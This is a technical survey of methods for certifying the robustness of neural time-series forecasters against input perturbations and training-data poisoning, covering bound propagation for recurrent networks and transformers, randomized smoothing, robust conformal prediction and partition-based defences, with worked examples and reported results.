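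Even the best planes can be far apart. When x and y both range from −1 to 1, the surface has height −0.557 at the corner (1, −1) and 0.205 at the opposite corner (−1, 1). A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners, so a plane below the surface can be no higher than −0.176 there. By the same argument with the other two corners, a plane above the surface must be at least 0.176 there. The planes are therefore at least 0.35 apart at the centre, where the surface's height is 0. If x and y range only from −0.5 to 0.5, the smallest possible gap is 0.11, about a third as large.

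Errors compound in an LSTM because wide ranges at one step give loose bounding planes, which make the ranges wider and the planes looser at the next step.

Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover, finds each plane in three steps:

1. It samples 100 points on the surface and uses a linear program to find the plane that lies closest below them.
2. The plane may still cut through the surface between the samples. Prover finds the largest violation exactly, by checking the corners and every point where the slopes of the plane and the surface match.
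3. It lowers the plane by that amount, which makes the bound sound.

The closest plane doesn't always give the tightest final bound, so Prover also computes planes from samples in four triangular parts of the rectangle and uses gradient steps to find the best mixture of the five. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so the search can't make the proof unsound.

On the sliced digits, Prover took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with mixtures. POPQORN, a verifier from 2019, took 2,160 seconds and certified smaller errors. In a separate test, Ryou and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.01 in all slices at once. Of the images that a network with 32 memory units classified correctly, Prover certified 91% with four slices and 63% with seven.

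They also verified networks that recognise spoken words, and one with four layers of 256 units that recognises six human activities from a phone's motion sensors. The motion data resembles a forecaster's input more than the images do, but the network still outputs a label rather than a forecast.

The classifiers in the speech experiments square the signal's frequency components and take logarithms before passing the results to the network. At one noise level, the single-plane version of Prover certified 70% of spoken-digit recordings when it bounded these operations with planes, compared with 20% when it used plain intervals. Verification of a forecaster that takes the logarithm of sales or load could lose precision in the same way before the data reaches the network.

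### Choosing the two planes together

In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose the upper and lower planes together, whereas Prover finds them separately. The planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a block whose volume is the area of the rectangle times the gap between the planes at the centre. A single linear program can therefore minimise the volume without averaging over sample points.

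Minimising the volume alone leaves some planes tied. In the example above, planes with different tilts all reach the best possible height of −0.176 at the centre. The verifier, DeepPrism, breaks ties by adding a second term that favours flatter planes. Lin and colleagues tried a range of weights and settled on 0.674 for the volume term and 0.326 for the tilt term.

The table gives the percentage of digit images certified for errors of up to 0.012 when each verifier uses one plane on each side. RNN-Guard is a verifier from 2023.

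| Slices | Units per layer | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism took 11% to 22% longer than Prover across the networks tested. Its advantage in certification was much smaller on data other than images. It certified at most two percentage points more than Prover on a set of 35 spoken words, and one to eleven points more on film reviews, until almost nothing could be certified. The difference on images is also small when both verifiers mix several planes, as Prover does in its slower version.

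How the verifier divides the rectangle matters more in that case. For errors of up to 0.02, DeepPrism certified 20% of images when it took its extra planes from four triangles and 54% when it took them from four smaller rectangles. Both methods ran in about the same time. With 16 rectangles, it certified 64% but took almost twice as long.

### Splitting neurons at selected time steps

Branch and bound also works on recurrent networks, but choosing which neurons to split is harder because each one appears once per time step. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) splits only neurons that seem likely to affect the result. The method first runs ordinary bound propagation. If that fails, it lists the neurons whose inputs can be positive or negative, estimates how much each contributes to the output, and keeps the top five. It then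 splits these from the earliest time step to the latest, because a split at an early step also tightens the bounds at every later step.

Unlike a ReLU, a tanh or sigmoid unit stays curved on both sides of a split, so splitting brings its bounding lines closer together but doesn't make them exact. For LSTM gates, the method therefore searches for the split point that minimizes the area between the lines, and this point may not be zero.

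Lin and Hong tested the method on classifiers of pen strokes and of photographs reshaped into sequences. For each of 50 samples, they increased the allowed error in steps of 0.001 until bound propagation failed, then checked whether splitting could certify the sample at that error. Each success therefore raised the certified error by at least 0.001, a modest gain.

The method succeeded less often on longer sequences. On photographs, using ReLU networks with 32 memory units, it recovered 33 of 47 failed samples with eight time steps and 17 of 50 with 32 steps. With 128 units and 32 steps, it recovered only four of 50. On LSTMs, it recovered 19 to 38 samples with two time steps, depending on network width, but only 8 to 15 with seven steps. Each extra time step adds relaxation error, while the number of splits stays limited.

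Seven steps is very short for a forecaster, since even a day of hourly readings has 24. Lin and Hong's results suggest that a few splits would remove little of the error that builds up over 24 LSTM steps.

### Invariants instead of copies

An invariant is a statement about a recurrent network's memory that holds at the start and that every update preserves. A verifier that can prove one doesn't need a copy of the network for every step.

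Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one memory unit, m. At each step it computes v = relu(m + x) and stores v as the new m. The input x can be anything from −3 to 3, and the task is to prove that v stays below 16 for five steps. The proof uses the invariant m ≤ 3(t − 1), where t is the step number. The invariant holds at step 1, where m is 0. If it holds at step t, then v is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at step t + 1. Therefore v is at most 15 over the five steps, which is below 16.

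Their tool, RnnVerify, automates this argument. It replaces each memory unit with an ordinary input that can take any value the invariant allows, and adds one input for the time t, so the size of the network doesn't depend on the number of steps. Marabou then checks both the invariant and the property. RnnVerify loosens the invariant if it fails, and tightens it if it holds but is too weak to prove the property. When several memory units affect one another, changing one limit can invalidate the others, so a mixed-integer program proposes all the limits together.

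On a small network, RnnVerify proved a property over 180 time steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool that unrolls the network had not finished after 24 hours. The main test used six networks that identify speakers by voice, each with about 220 neurons and one or two recurrent layers of up to eight memory units. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries (67%), and the rest were inconclusive. The median query took about five seconds, and the longest took 95 minutes.

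These queries were easier than queries about a forecaster would be. The clean input was a single point repeated at every step, whereas the readings in a real window vary. Each query also tested only whether the output could switch to the label with the second-highest score, although the networks distinguished 20 speakers.

The tool proved fewer queries as sequences grew longer because its limits on the memory grow in proportion to time. Real memory values usually level off, so the limits get looser at every step. The feedback rule from the start of this section is a harder case because separate limits on y(t) and y(t−1) bring back the growth by a factor of 1.87 per step, which soon exceeds any limit proportional to time.

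A curved invariant solves this. Define

V(t) = y(t)² − 1.5·y(t)·y(t−1) + 0.7·y(t−1)².

Substituting the rule for y(t+1) shows that V(t+1) = 0.7·V(t) exactly. With errors of up to 1 MW in both readings, V starts at no more than 3.2, and y(t)² is never more than about 5.09 times V(t). The movement after t steps is therefore at most 4.04 × 0.84^t MW. For 24 hours ahead, the bound is 0.056 MW, close to the true maximum of 0.054 MW. The same formula covers every horizon.

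RnnVerify can't use this invariant because V contains squares and products. Jacoby and colleagues chose linear limits because most verifiers accept them, and they name more expressive invariants as the next step.

Researchers tested all four verifiers on classifiers rather than forecasters:

| Verifier | Tasks | Time steps | Largest recurrent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| RnnVerify, Jacoby and colleagues | Speaker recognition | 2 to 20 | 2 layers of 8 units |
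| Prover, Ryou and colleagues | Images, speech, motion sensors | 4 or 7 for images, about 15 for spoken digits | 4 layers of 256 units |
| DeepPrism, Lin and colleagues | Images, speech, film reviews | 4 or 7 for images | 1 layer of 128 units for images |
| Selective splitting, Lin and Hong | Images, pen strokes | 8 to 45, or 1 to 7 for LSTMs | 128 units, or 32 for LSTMs |

The bounds on the memory don't depend on what the last layer outputs, so the same methods can also bound a predicted number. But the percentages don't apply to forecasts, because they measure how often the bounds were tight enough to prove that a label still scored above the others, and a forecast has no competing labels.

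### State-space forecasters

State-space models are recurrent too, but in the basic form each layer's update is linear:

h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t), with output C·h(t).

A single linear state-space layer is much easier to verify than an LSTM. A reading that is k steps old has weight C·Aᵏ·B in the layer's output. If each reading can be off by up to r, then by the dual-norm rule the largest possible change in the output is exactly r times the sum of the absolute values of these weights.

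The feedback rule becomes a model of this kind if a new input x(t) enters at every step. Each input's effect on the output is 1 at first and 1.5, 1.55 and 1.275 after one, two and three steps, and then it oscillates and dies away. The absolute values of these effects add up to about 9.3, so errors of up to 1 MW in every input can move the output by at most about 9.3 MW, even if the window is infinitely long.

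Forecasters usually stack several state-space layers with nonlinear operations between them, and the verifier has to relax those operations as in any other network. Some newer designs, such as Mamba, also compute parts of the update from the input. An altered reading then changes both the memory and the number that multiplies it, which creates the same difficulty as an LSTM's gates.

### Why attention is hard to bound

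A transformer turns each time step, or each short stretch of the window, into a list of numbers called a token. An attention head then computes three things from every token, all by linear formulas: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares the query qᵢ with every key kⱼ and uses the results to average the values vⱼ:

score: sⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

weight: aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

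output: a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ.

Here d is the length of a query. The formula for the weights, called the softmax, makes them all positive and makes them add up to one.

An altered reading can change the query, the keys and the values together. Each attention score is then a product of two perturbed quantities, and so is each term aⱼvⱼ of the output. In an ordinary layer, one factor in each product is a fixed weight.

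The softmax adds another dependence that interval arithmetic does not track. Suppose a head attends to two past hours, and each score can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73, but a verifier that bounds the softmax's numerator and denominator separately gets a range from 0.18 to 1.36. Even with the exact ranges, the verifier must also account for the weights adding up to one. If the value is 100 MW for both hours, any weighted average is 100 MW, but without this constraint the verifier would allow anything from 54 to 146 MW.

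Transformers also normalize each token, which has the same side effect as normalizing the input window. Dividing by the spread is another operation on two perturbed quantities.

### Tighter bounds on products

A product of two bounded numbers has two natural lower planes. If q and k both lie between 0 and 2, then

qk ≥ 0 and qk ≥ 2q + 2k − 4.

The second inequality holds because (2 − q)(2 − k) is never negative. An earlier verifier for transformers always used the same one of the two planes. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show how to combine the planes in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*.

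Suppose a later layer computes qk − q − k, whose smallest value is −2. Each plane alone gives a lower bound of −4. Their average, q + k − 2, gives a lower bound of exactly −2.

To find good mixtures, Liu and colleagues write the higher of the two planes, L₁ and L₂, as L₁ + relu(L₂ − L₁). The verifier then replaces this ReLU with a line of slope α, which gives the mixture (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂. Choosing the mixture is then the same as choosing a slope in α-CROWN, so existing methods apply. One version of their verifier, r-BuFFeT, picks one of the planes with a quick rule. The other, o-BuFFeT, adjusts every α by gradient steps.

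The tests of r-BuFFeT and o-BuFFeT used transformers that classify film and business reviews as positive or negative, with ten models and 140 tasks for each. With one layer, the largest error they could certify was about the same as with the earlier verifier. With six layers, it was up to 1.8 times as large with r-BuFFeT and up to 3.6 times as large with o-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, it was up to about 2.7 times as large. The gain grows with depth because looseness in one layer's bounds carries over to the next, much as it does between time steps in a recurrent network.

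The tests perturbed one word at a time, which corresponds to errors at a single time step, but a forecaster's sensors can all be slightly wrong throughout the window. All the models except TinyBERT also used a simplified normalization that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Many forecasters do divide by it, often on the raw window as well as inside the network.

### How loose are the bounds on attention?

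*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) examines how far a bound for a single attention head can be from the true worst case.

In his analysis, the difficulty comes from the product of queries and keys, not from the softmax. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can compute the exact worst case efficiently, even when every key and value varies. If the query varies too and the tokens lie in boxes, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens. Once the scores can change by a constant amount, even finding a good approximation is hard.

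Ataei's bound treats every product of two unknowns as a new unknown. These products form a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, which keeps them consistent with one another. For the exponential in the softmax, the lower bound is the exponential itself and the upper bound is a chord. The resulting problem is convex, so standard solvers can handle it.

This bound's advantage over interval bounds is greatest when the allowed error is small, because the gap between the bound and the true worst case shrinks with the square of the allowed error. Suppose the bound overestimates the movement of the output by 20%. Halving the allowed error roughly halves the movement but cuts the gap to a quarter, so the overestimate drops to about 10%. With interval bounds, the gap only halves, so a 20% overestimate would stay at about 20% however small the error is.

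Methods such as CROWN lose precision because they bound one operation at a time. Suppose two operations leave the terms ab and −ab, where a and b are errors of up to r. The terms cancel, but a verifier that bounds them separately adds r² for each. Ataei shows that no choice of slopes avoids this kind of loss.

He tested the bound on artificial heads and on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The bound was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. A failed CROWN proof is therefore weak evidence that an attention head is fragile. But certifying one head doesn't certify a forecaster, which has many heads in successive layers. He also applied the errors to already normalized tokens, so the tests didn't include the effect of normalization on raw readings.

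The result for fixed queries could still be useful in forecasting. Suppose a model predicts the next hour by attending from the latest time step, and an engineer trusts the latest readings but not the older ones. In the first layer, the query for that step is fixed and only the older keys and values vary, so the head's worst case can be computed exactly. The result no longer applies in the next layer, where every query can vary because the first layer's output mixes trusted and untrusted readings.

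## What does randomized smoothing guarantee for a forecast?

Randomized smoothing needs only a model's outputs, so it works on forecasters of any size or design. Bound propagation needs the model's weights and a separate relaxation for each new type of operation. To smooth a forecaster, the user makes many copies of the input window, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them, and takes the mean or median of the results as the forecast. The noise level limits how fast this smoothed forecast can change as the input changes, however erratic the original model is.

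### The mean of the noisy forecasts

Let f be the original forecaster. The smoothed forecaster is

g(x) = the mean of f(x + e),

where every entry of e is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The guarantee for the mean requires the outputs of f to stay in a known range [l, u]. Write p = (g(x) − l)/(u − l) for the position of the smoothed forecast in that range. Yoon and colleagues build on an earlier result which implies that, for every change δ with Euclidean length of at most r,

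l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof uses the worst possible f, which has the highest mean at the altered window among all functions with the same mean at the clean window. This f outputs u where noisy copies of the altered window are most common relative to noisy copies of the clean one, and l everywhere else. The points where it outputs u lie furthest in the direction of δ, so f jumps from l to u at a single threshold along that direction. Noisy copies of the clean window pass the threshold with probability p, and shifting the window by r raises that probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

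For example, suppose forecasts can range from 0 to 100 MW, the smoothed forecast is 50 MW, the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 MW, and the change is at most r = 0.25 MW. Then p = 0.5 and r/σ = 0.5. Since Φ(−0.5) = 0.309 and Φ(0.5) = 0.691, the smoothed forecast for the altered window must lie between 30.9 and 69.1 MW.

Some forecasters reach these limits, such as one that outputs 0 MW when the latest reading is below 110 MW and 100 MW otherwise. At a reading of 110 MW, half of the noisy copies fall on each side of the threshold, so the smoothed forecast is 50 MW. At 110.25 MW, 69.1% of the copies are above the threshold, so the smoothed forecast is 69.1 MW.

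The guarantee is very loose for models that are less sensitive to input changes. Smoothing leaves the linear load forecaster unchanged because the noise averages out. By the dual-norm rule, an input change of 0.25 MW moves its forecast by at most 0.42 MW. If its outputs are limited to a 100 MW range centred on the clean forecast, the smoothing bound for the same change is 19.1 MW.

More noise tightens the bound, but the noise needed can be larger than the load itself. To guarantee a tolerance of 5 MW in a 100 MW range, the noise's standard deviation σ must be about eight times the perturbation radius r. The smallest Euclidean ball that contains a box of ±2 MW around 96 readings has a radius of 19.6 MW, so σ must be about 156 MW on a load of about 100 MW.

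### The median of the noisy forecasts

Median smoothing doesn't need a known output range. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound for any percentile. With the same noise of 0.5 MW and change of 0.25 MW, the median forecast for the altered window lies between the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles of the noisy forecasts for the clean window. These numbers match those in the first example, but here they are percentiles instead of megawatts.

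This follows from the bound on the mean. Let v be the 69.1st percentile of the clean window's noisy forecasts, and score each noisy forecast 1 if it is at most v and 0 otherwise. The mean score is 0.691 for the clean window and, by the bound, at least 0.5 for the altered one, so the altered window's median is at most v.

For the load forecaster, the noisy forecasts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.83 MW. Their 69.1st percentile is half a standard deviation above the median, which gives a limit of 0.42 MW, equal to the true worst case. But the median can also give a worse limit than the mean. Half of the threshold forecaster's noisy outputs are 0 and half are 100, so its median can jump between 0 and 100.

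### Using the variance and the slope

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, return to the mean but use more information about the noisy outputs. If their variance is V, the smoothed forecast can move by at most

√V · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1).

If the slope of the smoothed forecast at the clean window is also known, with Euclidean length G, the limit becomes

r·G + √(V − σ²G²) · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²).

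The first term is the movement a straight line with that slope would make. The second covers the part of the variance that a straight line doesn't explain, and for a linear forecaster it is zero. For noise of 0.5 MW and a change of 0.25 MW, and ignoring sampling error, the limits are:

| Smoothing and information used | Load forecaster (MW) | Threshold forecaster (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, output range of 100 MW | 19.1 | 19.1 |
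| Mean, variance | 0.44 | 26.6 |
| Mean, variance and slope | 0.42 | 25.5 |
| Median, percentiles | 0.42 | 100 |
| True largest movement of the mean | 0.42 | 19.1 |

No bound is best for both forecasters, but a user can compute all three for the mean and keep the smallest.

Zhang and Frank tested their bounds on a model that estimates the rotation angle of handwritten digits. They report that adding the slope gave much tighter certificates than α-smoothing, an earlier method for numerical outputs. They also object that α-smoothing bounds the distance between the smoothed output and the original model's output, although the user deploys the smoothed model. Their own certificate is centred on the smoothed prediction, as a forecast tolerance should be.

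In practice, the user must estimate V from samples. If the outputs have no known range, a finite sample cannot rule out a rare, enormous output that would make the true variance much larger than the estimate.

### What the certificate covers and what it costs

These guarantees apply only to the smoothed model. The two-tree forecaster from the section on exact methods jumps by 4 when a reading crosses 5. With noise of 0.5, its smoothed mean moves by at most 0.8 when the reading changes by 0.25. The original trees still jump by 4, so an engineer who certifies the smoothed version but deploys the original has no guarantee.

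Computing the exact mean or median would take infinitely many runs, so the user estimates it from a sample. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues sort the sampled outputs and use the binomial distribution to choose ranks that give valid limits with 99.9% confidence. With 1,000 runs, the upper limit for the median example is about the 737th smallest forecast instead of the 691st. The load forecaster's limit widens from 0.42 MW to about 0.53 MW, or to about 0.45 MW with 10,000 runs.

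The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample gives a false limit. A 24-hour forecast needs 48 limits, so the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4.8%, unless the user sets a stricter confidence level for each. Deterministic bounds avoid this risk because they don't depend on random samples.

The runs can also take a lot of computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used 2,000 runs per photograph to smooth an image classifier, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. They then replaced the 1,950 runs with a single run and a decision rule tuned on other images. The share of certified images fell from 70% to 56%, and the guarantee became weaker. The new guarantee limits how often the rule approves a label that an attack has changed, averaged over many inputs, so it doesn't protect any particular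 input.

### Smoothed forecasters under attack

In 2022, Yoon and colleagues applied smoothing to DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster that draws possible future paths at random. Their version draws each of 100 paths from a copy of the input window with its own random noise. Since DeepAR draws many paths anyway, smoothing adds little computation.

Their guarantee limits how far the whole forecast distribution can move. For very small changes, the Wasserstein distance per unit of change is at most

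(1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(y))) dy,

where φ is the standard normal density and G(y) is the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most y. If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation s, this works out at s/σ. A forecast with a standard deviation of 10 MW, smoothed with noise of 2 MW, could therefore move by up to 5 MW for each megawatt of error. A wide forecast distribution weakens the guarantee because the bound treats all of its spread as possible sensitivity to the input, even when the spread reflects real uncertainty about the future. A second result covers changes of any size, provided that extreme forecasts are rare enough.

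Yoon and colleagues measured errors under attack but didn't report certified limits. They scaled both the noise and the attack to each reading. An attack of size 1 could double one reading, or change each of 96 readings by about 10%. The smoothing noise was 50% of each reading, or 10% for the electricity data. They also trained some models on data with 10% noise. The table shows the error of the next-step forecast as a percentage of the actual values, averaged over ten runs.

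| Data | Attack size | Original | Smoothed | Trained on noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Exchange rates | 1 | 28.4 | 26.0 | 13.3 | 12.4 |
| Road traffic | 0 | 14.6 | 19.6 | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Road traffic | 1 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| Electricity | 0 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Electricity | 1 | 55.5 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 40.3 |

Smoothing alone reduced the error under attack only modestly, and didn't reduce it at all on the electricity dataset. It also raised the error on clean traffic data by about a third. Training on noisy data helped much more on two of the three datasets, but it doesn't provide a certificate.

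Yoon and colleagues also tested smoothing against a false reading that arrives after the first forecast, adding the noise to the new readings instead of the old ones. On a set of daily series, doubling the newest reading changed the later forecasts by 27% without smoothing and 19% with it. But when the new reading was correct, smoothing increased the change from 0.7% to 3.7%.

Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, extended the attack and the defence to models that forecast several series together. Their attacker never touches the history of the target series. It alters a few of the others, for example by trading in some shares to mislead the forecast for another share. The perturbation set is

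δ = 0 for the target series, δ ≠ 0 for at most k other series, and |δ| ≤ η for every reading.

One version of the attack uses gradients to perturb every series, then keeps only the changes to the k series it altered most. The other learns a probability distribution over which series to alter and by how much. It limits the expected number of altered series to at most k, so a single attack can alter more than k.

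The tests used DeepVAR, a model related to DeepAR, on ten series at a time and allowed changes of up to half the largest past reading. The table gives results for one electricity customer as average quantile loss, which measures the error of the predicted quantiles relative to actual consumption.

| Limit on altered series (k) | Slope attack, original | Slope attack, smoothed | Learned attack, original | Learned attack, smoothed |
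|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.285 | 0.218 | 0.291 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.436 | 0.594 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.556 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 1.032 | 0.892 |

Altering one other customer's history raised the loss by 20% with the first attack and 50% with the second. An attack designed on a single-series model did about a third as much damage to DeepVAR as one designed on DeepVAR itself.

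Smoothing reduced the damage from some attacks and increased it from others. Much of its advantage on clean data came from training the model on noisy data, which reduced the loss to 0.229 even without smoothing. When all nine other series could be attacked, training against simulated attacks gave the lowest losses, 0.750 and 0.647, but provided no certificate.

The certificate in the paper is too weak to cover these attacks. It guarantees that the probability of the forecasts staying below any given set of values changes by at most √d·‖δ‖/σ, where d is the number of series. With ten series, this limit exceeds 1, the most a probability can change, once ‖δ‖ is more than about a third of σ. The bound on the mean gives a better limit, 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1, which doesn't depend on the number of series. But the smoothing noise was 10% of each reading, so a 50% change in a single reading is five times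 σ, and even the better limit is then 0.99.

### Pedestrian paths and time warping

A forecast can also be a path. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, smoothed four models that read 3.2 seconds of a pedestrian's movement and predict the next 4.8 seconds. They turn the forecast into a yes-or-no question by asking whether the predicted path stays, on average, within a distance s of the path the pedestrian actually took. If at least a share p of the noisy runs pass, where p is more than half, then at least half would still pass after any change of length up to

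R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The researchers used 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence. Even if every run passes, the largest radius this sample can certify is about 3.2σ.

The effect on accuracy depended on the model. As the noise rose to one metre, the average error of MemoNet grew from 0.21 to 0.59 metres, while that of Trajectron++ fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.26. These figures count only the best of 20 predicted paths, and the main certificate likewise requires only the best path to be safe. This is a limitation because a car cannot identify the best path.

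A stricter version requires all the predicted paths to be safe. For one pedestrian outside a hotel, with noise of 0.3 metres and 1,000 noisy copies, Trajectron++ had a certified radius of 0.73 metres, the largest possible with that sample size. Another model, AgentFormer, had no certificate for s = 2 metres and a certified radius of only 0.25 metres for s = 3 metres.

Both versions compare predictions with the true future path, so the certificate can be used to evaluate models on recorded data but can't be computed while the car is driving. Zhang and Frank's method doesn't need the true path because it sets the tolerance around the smoothed forecast itself.

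Liu, Alpcan and colleagues use median smoothing to certify anomaly detectors against time warping. A detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, so the percentile limits give a Euclidean radius r within which no change to the data can switch the alarm. The method then converts r into a warping distance.

The conversion first measures how much the series varies over short periods. For each reading, it takes the largest difference from any reading within w time steps, the furthest that warping may shift a value. R is the Euclidean length of these differences and M is the largest of them. If r is at most R, there is no useful guarantee. Otherwise the certified warping distance is

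√(M² + r² − R²) − M.

For the readings 100, 104 and 110 MW and w = 1, the differences are 4, 6 and 6 MW, so R is 9.4 MW and M is 6 MW. A Euclidean radius of 9 MW certifies no warping distance, while a radius of 12 MW certifies a warping distance of 3.6 MW. Series that rise and fall steeply, such as daily load, therefore need a lot of smoothing noise.

Under warping attacks, the method improved the detectors' F1 score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms, by up to 18.7% compared with standard smoothing certificates. The same conversion would work for a smoothed forecast because the percentile limits apply to any numerical output. However, warping distance suits forecasting models less well than detectors.

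### Protecting the interval instead of the forecast

Conformal prediction gives a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. Suppose a utility has 99 past forecasts made from clean data, and the 90th smallest error is 6 MW. If the next case is exchangeable with those 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, a range of ±6 MW around the next forecast contains the actual load with at least 90% probability.

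Altered readings can break this guarantee. Robust conformal prediction restores it by widening the range. Meter errors of up to 2 MW can move the load forecast by up to 4.8 MW, so a range of ±10.8 MW still contains the actual load at least 90% of the time, whichever errors occur. The forecast itself can still move, so a planner who needs it to stay steady still needs a tolerance. With clean data the range is 101.4 to 123.0 MW, and the worst errors can shift it to 106.2 to 127.8 MW.

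Smoothing can supply a bound when no exact one is available. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) accept a candidate answer if it scores above a threshold on a large enough share of noisy copies of the input. If calibration sets the required share at 69.1% and the allowed change is half the noise level, an attack can lower the share only as far as 50%, so accepting answers at 50% preserves the coverage. One calculation serves every input, whereas earlier methods needed one for each calibration or test case. In tests on small photographs, about 150 noisy runs per input were enough for small prediction sets, compared with about 10,000 for earlier methods.

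Ordinary time series don't usually meet the exchangeability condition, because their order matters. Load follows the seasons, demand grows, and a large error at noon makes a large error at one o'clock more likely. Suppose the utility calibrated its ±6 MW range in mild weather and a heatwave doubles the typical error. If the errors are normally distributed, the range then contains the actual load only about 59% of the time. The robust version doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee covers altered versions of a window only if the clean window is exchangeable with the calibration data.

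The condition is more plausible when each case comes from a separate machine. If an engineer calibrates a remaining-life forecaster on one random window from each of 99 engines, and the next engine comes from the same fleet and has had similar use, the order of the engines is uninformative. The coverage guarantee then holds for one random window from the new engine, but not for every later forecast as that engine wears out.

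## Can a forecast be certified against corrupted training data?

All the guarantees so far treat the trained model as fixed and cover changes to its input at forecast time. Poisoning the training data can distort later forecasts even when their input windows are clean. *BadTime* (2025) describes an attack that trains a long-term forecaster to respond to a trigger, a short pattern that pushes the forecast towards values the attacker chose. The attack still worked when the attacker altered only 1% of the training samples.

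A certificate against poisoning needs a set of allowed histories instead of a set of allowed windows. Let f_D be the model that a fixed training procedure produces from the data D, and let P(D) be the set of altered versions of D. The forecast for a window x is robust if

for every D' in P(D), |f_D'(x) − f_D(x)| ≤ ε.

This is harder to prove than the earlier specifications because every D' produces a different model, so the verifier has to bound the training as well as the forecast.

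### What the attacker may change

A forecaster learns from examples, each of which pairs an input window with the value that followed it, called the target. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller et al., 2024) defines two kinds of poisoning set. A bounded set lets the attacker change up to n examples, shifting each input value by at most a and each target by at most b. An unbounded set lets the attacker add or remove up to n examples, and the added ones can contain anything.

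With a = 0, the bounded set covers only altered targets. This suits a remaining-life model whose targets come from maintenance records, which someone could falsify without changing the sensor logs. It is a poor fit for a load forecaster, because the load at three o'clock is the target of one example and an input to later ones.

### One reading, 25 examples

Suppose a forecaster predicts the next hourly value from the previous 24 and trains on a window starting at every hour (a stride of 1). A single altered reading then corrupts 25 training examples, 24 as an input and one as the target. In general, the count is the input length plus the forecast horizon, so a model that predicts the next day from a week of hourly data uses each reading 168 + 24 = 192 times.

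Certificates usually count altered examples, so users have to convert that count into altered readings. With the 24-hour window, each reading appears in 25 examples, so a certificate for 100 altered examples covers any four altered readings. It also covers one run of 76 consecutive readings, because neighbouring readings share most of their examples and a run of k readings affects only k + 24. The converted guarantee is valid but pessimistic, because it also covers attacks that change the 25 copies of a reading to different values.

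Training on windows that don't overlap would put each reading in only one example, but would leave a twenty-fifth as many examples.

### Splitting the history among 101 models

A simple defence is to cut the history into 101 blocks that share no readings, train a separate model on each, and use the median of their forecasts. An altered reading can then affect only one model, however many of that model's training examples contain it.

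When the 101 clean forecasts are sorted from lowest to highest, the median is the 51st. If an attacker corrupts r blocks, with r at most 50, the new median stays between the (51 − r)th and the (51 + r)th clean forecasts. The upper limit holds because at least 51 + r clean forecasts are at or below it, and the attacker can change only r of them. At least 51 forecasts therefore remain at or below that limit, and so does the median. The same argument gives the lower limit.

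Suppose the clean forecasts run from 100 to 120 MW in steps of 0.2 MW. The median is 110 MW, and ten corrupted blocks can move it by at most 2 MW. It stays within 5 MW of its clean value with up to 25 corrupted blocks. This guarantee holds however the attacker changes the data inside a block, and for any model whose training always gives the same result from the same data.

The guarantee also covers all 24 hours if each model produces its own 24-hour forecast and the user takes the median for each hour, because the same r models are corrupted at every hour. If the user instead feeds each median back to all the models as an input, a change in the first hour's median reaches every model, so the guarantee covers only that hour.

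*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) derives this kind of certificate from earlier work on voting classifiers. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it on tables of independent records, including house prices in Austin and ground temperatures predicted from date, time and location. The percentages below are the shares of predictions certified to stay within 15% of the true price or 3°C of the true temperature. A change is one added or deleted record.

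| Data | Models | Certified for one change | Certified for more changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 51 | 59.9 | 29.9 (10 changes) |
| House prices | 301 | 51.0 | 29.7 (40 changes) |
| House prices | 701 | 43.9 | 25.3 (80 changes) |
| Temperature | 51 | 86.0 | 82.0 (20 changes) |
| Temperature | 1,501 | 85.2 | 54.3 (600 changes) |
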